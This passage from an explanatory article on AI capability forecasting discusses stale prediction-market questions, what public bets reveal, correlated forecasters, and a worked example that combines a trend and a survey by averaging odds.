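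Forecasts can also go out of date when few people contribute to them. In June 2026, Metaculus still listed September 2025 as the estimated date for the first AI-written post to be featured on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. Either the event had happened and nobody had settled the question, or its 14 forecasters had lost interest. The question about top-50 journals has only 23 forecasters.

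Another problem with Manifold is that traders are partly predicting the taste of the market's creator. A trader who expects AI to write excellent philosophy by 2030 might still bet against it because they suspect the creator will find it boring. Traders bet play money and can't collect until the creator decides, so they gain little by correcting a bad price years in advance.

Bets between individuals give even less information. Brundage promised to donate $20,000 if he lost, and Marcus $2,000. At face value, those stakes make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning (20,000 / 22,000). Forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17 per cent chance a few weeks later. But each man has also pledged to donate his sum if he wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. Both men also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

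Many forecasts can also reflect only a few independent opinions. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world, and several of them moved their forecasts earlier in November 2026 after reading the same METR report. Lifland and colleagues say it influenced them more than any other evidence. Forecasters who agree because they read the same report provide much weaker support than forecasters who reached the same answer separately.

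### Combining a trend, a survey and a discount

A forecaster can still get a usable number from all this. The example below is for the end of 2031, five years before the claim's deadline, and its inputs are only illustrative.

The table of time horizons in the previous section gives six dates for a 50 per cent success rate, three of them before the end of 2031. If all six are equally likely, the trend implies a 50 per cent chance that AI will reach that success rate by then.

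The next step is to lower the estimate to account for strict criteria. A long enough time horizon on software tasks doesn't guarantee an original argument or a book that specialists would be willing to finish. If a system with the necessary horizon had a 60 per cent chance of also meeting the strict criteria, the trend's 50 per cent would fall to 30 per cent.

Applying the same straight line as before to the survey's results gives about an 18 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2031. This figure needs no discount, because such machines would meet the strict criteria.

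To combine the two, convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and take the geometric mean:

√(0.43 × 0.22) ≈ 0.31

Odds of 0.31 correspond to a probability of about 23 per cent. Someone who trusted the trend twice as much as the survey would get about 26 per cent.

The forecasts are averaged because their inputs overlap. AI researchers know about recent progress when they answer a survey, so their answers partly repeat the trend. If two forecasters each gave a 70 per cent chance, multiplying their odds as if the forecasts were independent evidence would give 84 per cent, but if both had based their forecasts on the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70 per cent.

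For a forecaster who accepts the survey, the answer can't be lower than its 18 per cent for machines that can do everything, since those machines could also write the book. With a harsher discount, such as a 30 per cent chance of satisfying specialists, the same calculation gives only 16 per cent. The forecaster would then need to raise the answer to at least 18 per cent or explain why they think the AI researchers are too optimistic. With a mild discount, a 90 per cent chance of satisfying specialists, the answer is 30 per cent.
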